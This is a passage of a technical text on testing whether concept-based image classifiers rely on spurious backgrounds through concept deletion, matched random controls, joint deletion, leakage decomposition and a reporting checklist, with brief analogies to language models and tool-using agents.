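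Deleting almost any useful concepts can lower accuracy, so the appropriate control is to delete random sets with the same number of concepts and about the same total weight. Each weight should first be multiplied by the standard deviation of its concept's score, because a large weight on a nearly constant score does little to distinguish images. If deleting the bird concepts lowers accuracy on mismatched images no more than typical random deletions do, the fall reflects a general loss of information. If the bird concepts gave the best result of the 100 comparable selections in Rao and colleagues' model, the probability of this by chance would be 1 percent.

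*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, recommends a similar control for language models, in which researchers intervene on unrelated internal states. It also recommends checking that the effect holds on new examples.

Deleting concepts one at a time can miss a shortcut when concepts are redundant. Suppose a model predicts "waterbird" when the total score is positive and "landbird" when it is negative. For a landbird by a lake, the bird concepts contribute −1, and "lake" and "sea" contribute 1.5 each. The total is 2, so the model wrongly predicts "waterbird". Deleting either background concept leaves a total of 0.5 and the same wrong prediction, while deleting both leaves −1 and the right one. Researchers should therefore also delete related concepts together.

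The order of deletion can also mislead. If someone deletes "lake" first, the answer doesn't change. If they then delete "sea" as well, the answer is corrected, and "sea" seems to be the only cause. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes an equivalent problem in language models, where a search that discards one part at a time can miss one of two parts that work together.

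**Leakage.** Putting the same bird on different backgrounds measures the background effect that remains in the kept concepts, and it can also measure the effect that passed through the deleted ones. Let $D$ be the average class score of the birds on water minus their average score on land, and let $\delta_j$ again be this difference for the score of concept $j$. With a linear final layer,

$$D = \sum_{j\ \text{deleted}} w_j\,\delta_j + \sum_{j\ \text{kept}} w_j\,\delta_j$$

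In the earlier example, "lake" contributes 40 × 0.08 = 3.2. If water also raised the "waterbird body" score by 0.01, that concept would contribute 20 × 0.01 = 0.2, so 94 percent of the effect would pass through "lake". If the sums have opposite signs, reporting both is clearer than giving a percentage.

This calculation is the most direct test of the original claim, because it measures the background's effect in the intact model and divides it among the concepts. It doesn't depend on the threshold, and with a linear final layer it doesn't require deleting any concepts. With a non-linear layer, one can compare $D$ before and after deletion.

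*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes a comparable test for AI agents that choose between tools. In training, a particular text accompanied factual questions that required a web search. When the researchers added that text to mathematics questions, the agent searched the web instead of running code. The test is harder to run on real photographs such as those in MetaShift, because replacing the background could alter other features.

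### Reporting a deletion test

A paper that uses deletion to study reliance should report the following:

1. The dataset version, the number of training, validation and test images in each group, and the uncertainty of each group accuracy.
2. Every concept with a non-zero weight, who sorted the concepts, and whether they had already seen the group accuracies.
3. The value that replaced the deleted scores, the average shift this caused in the class scores, and any refitting.
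4. All four group accuracies for the intact model and for both edits, with the mean and standard deviation of the class scores in each group.
5. The same results after mean replacement, matched random deletions, and separate and joint deletion of related concepts.
6. The average change in class score, and the percentage of answers that change, when the same birds appear on the other background. The paper should give both figures before and after deletion.
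7. Results on kinds of scenery that were absent from training. Mueller recommends test sets that differ from the original data in controlled ways.

If researchers can add only one of these to the usual accuracy table, the test with swapped backgrounds would be the most useful.
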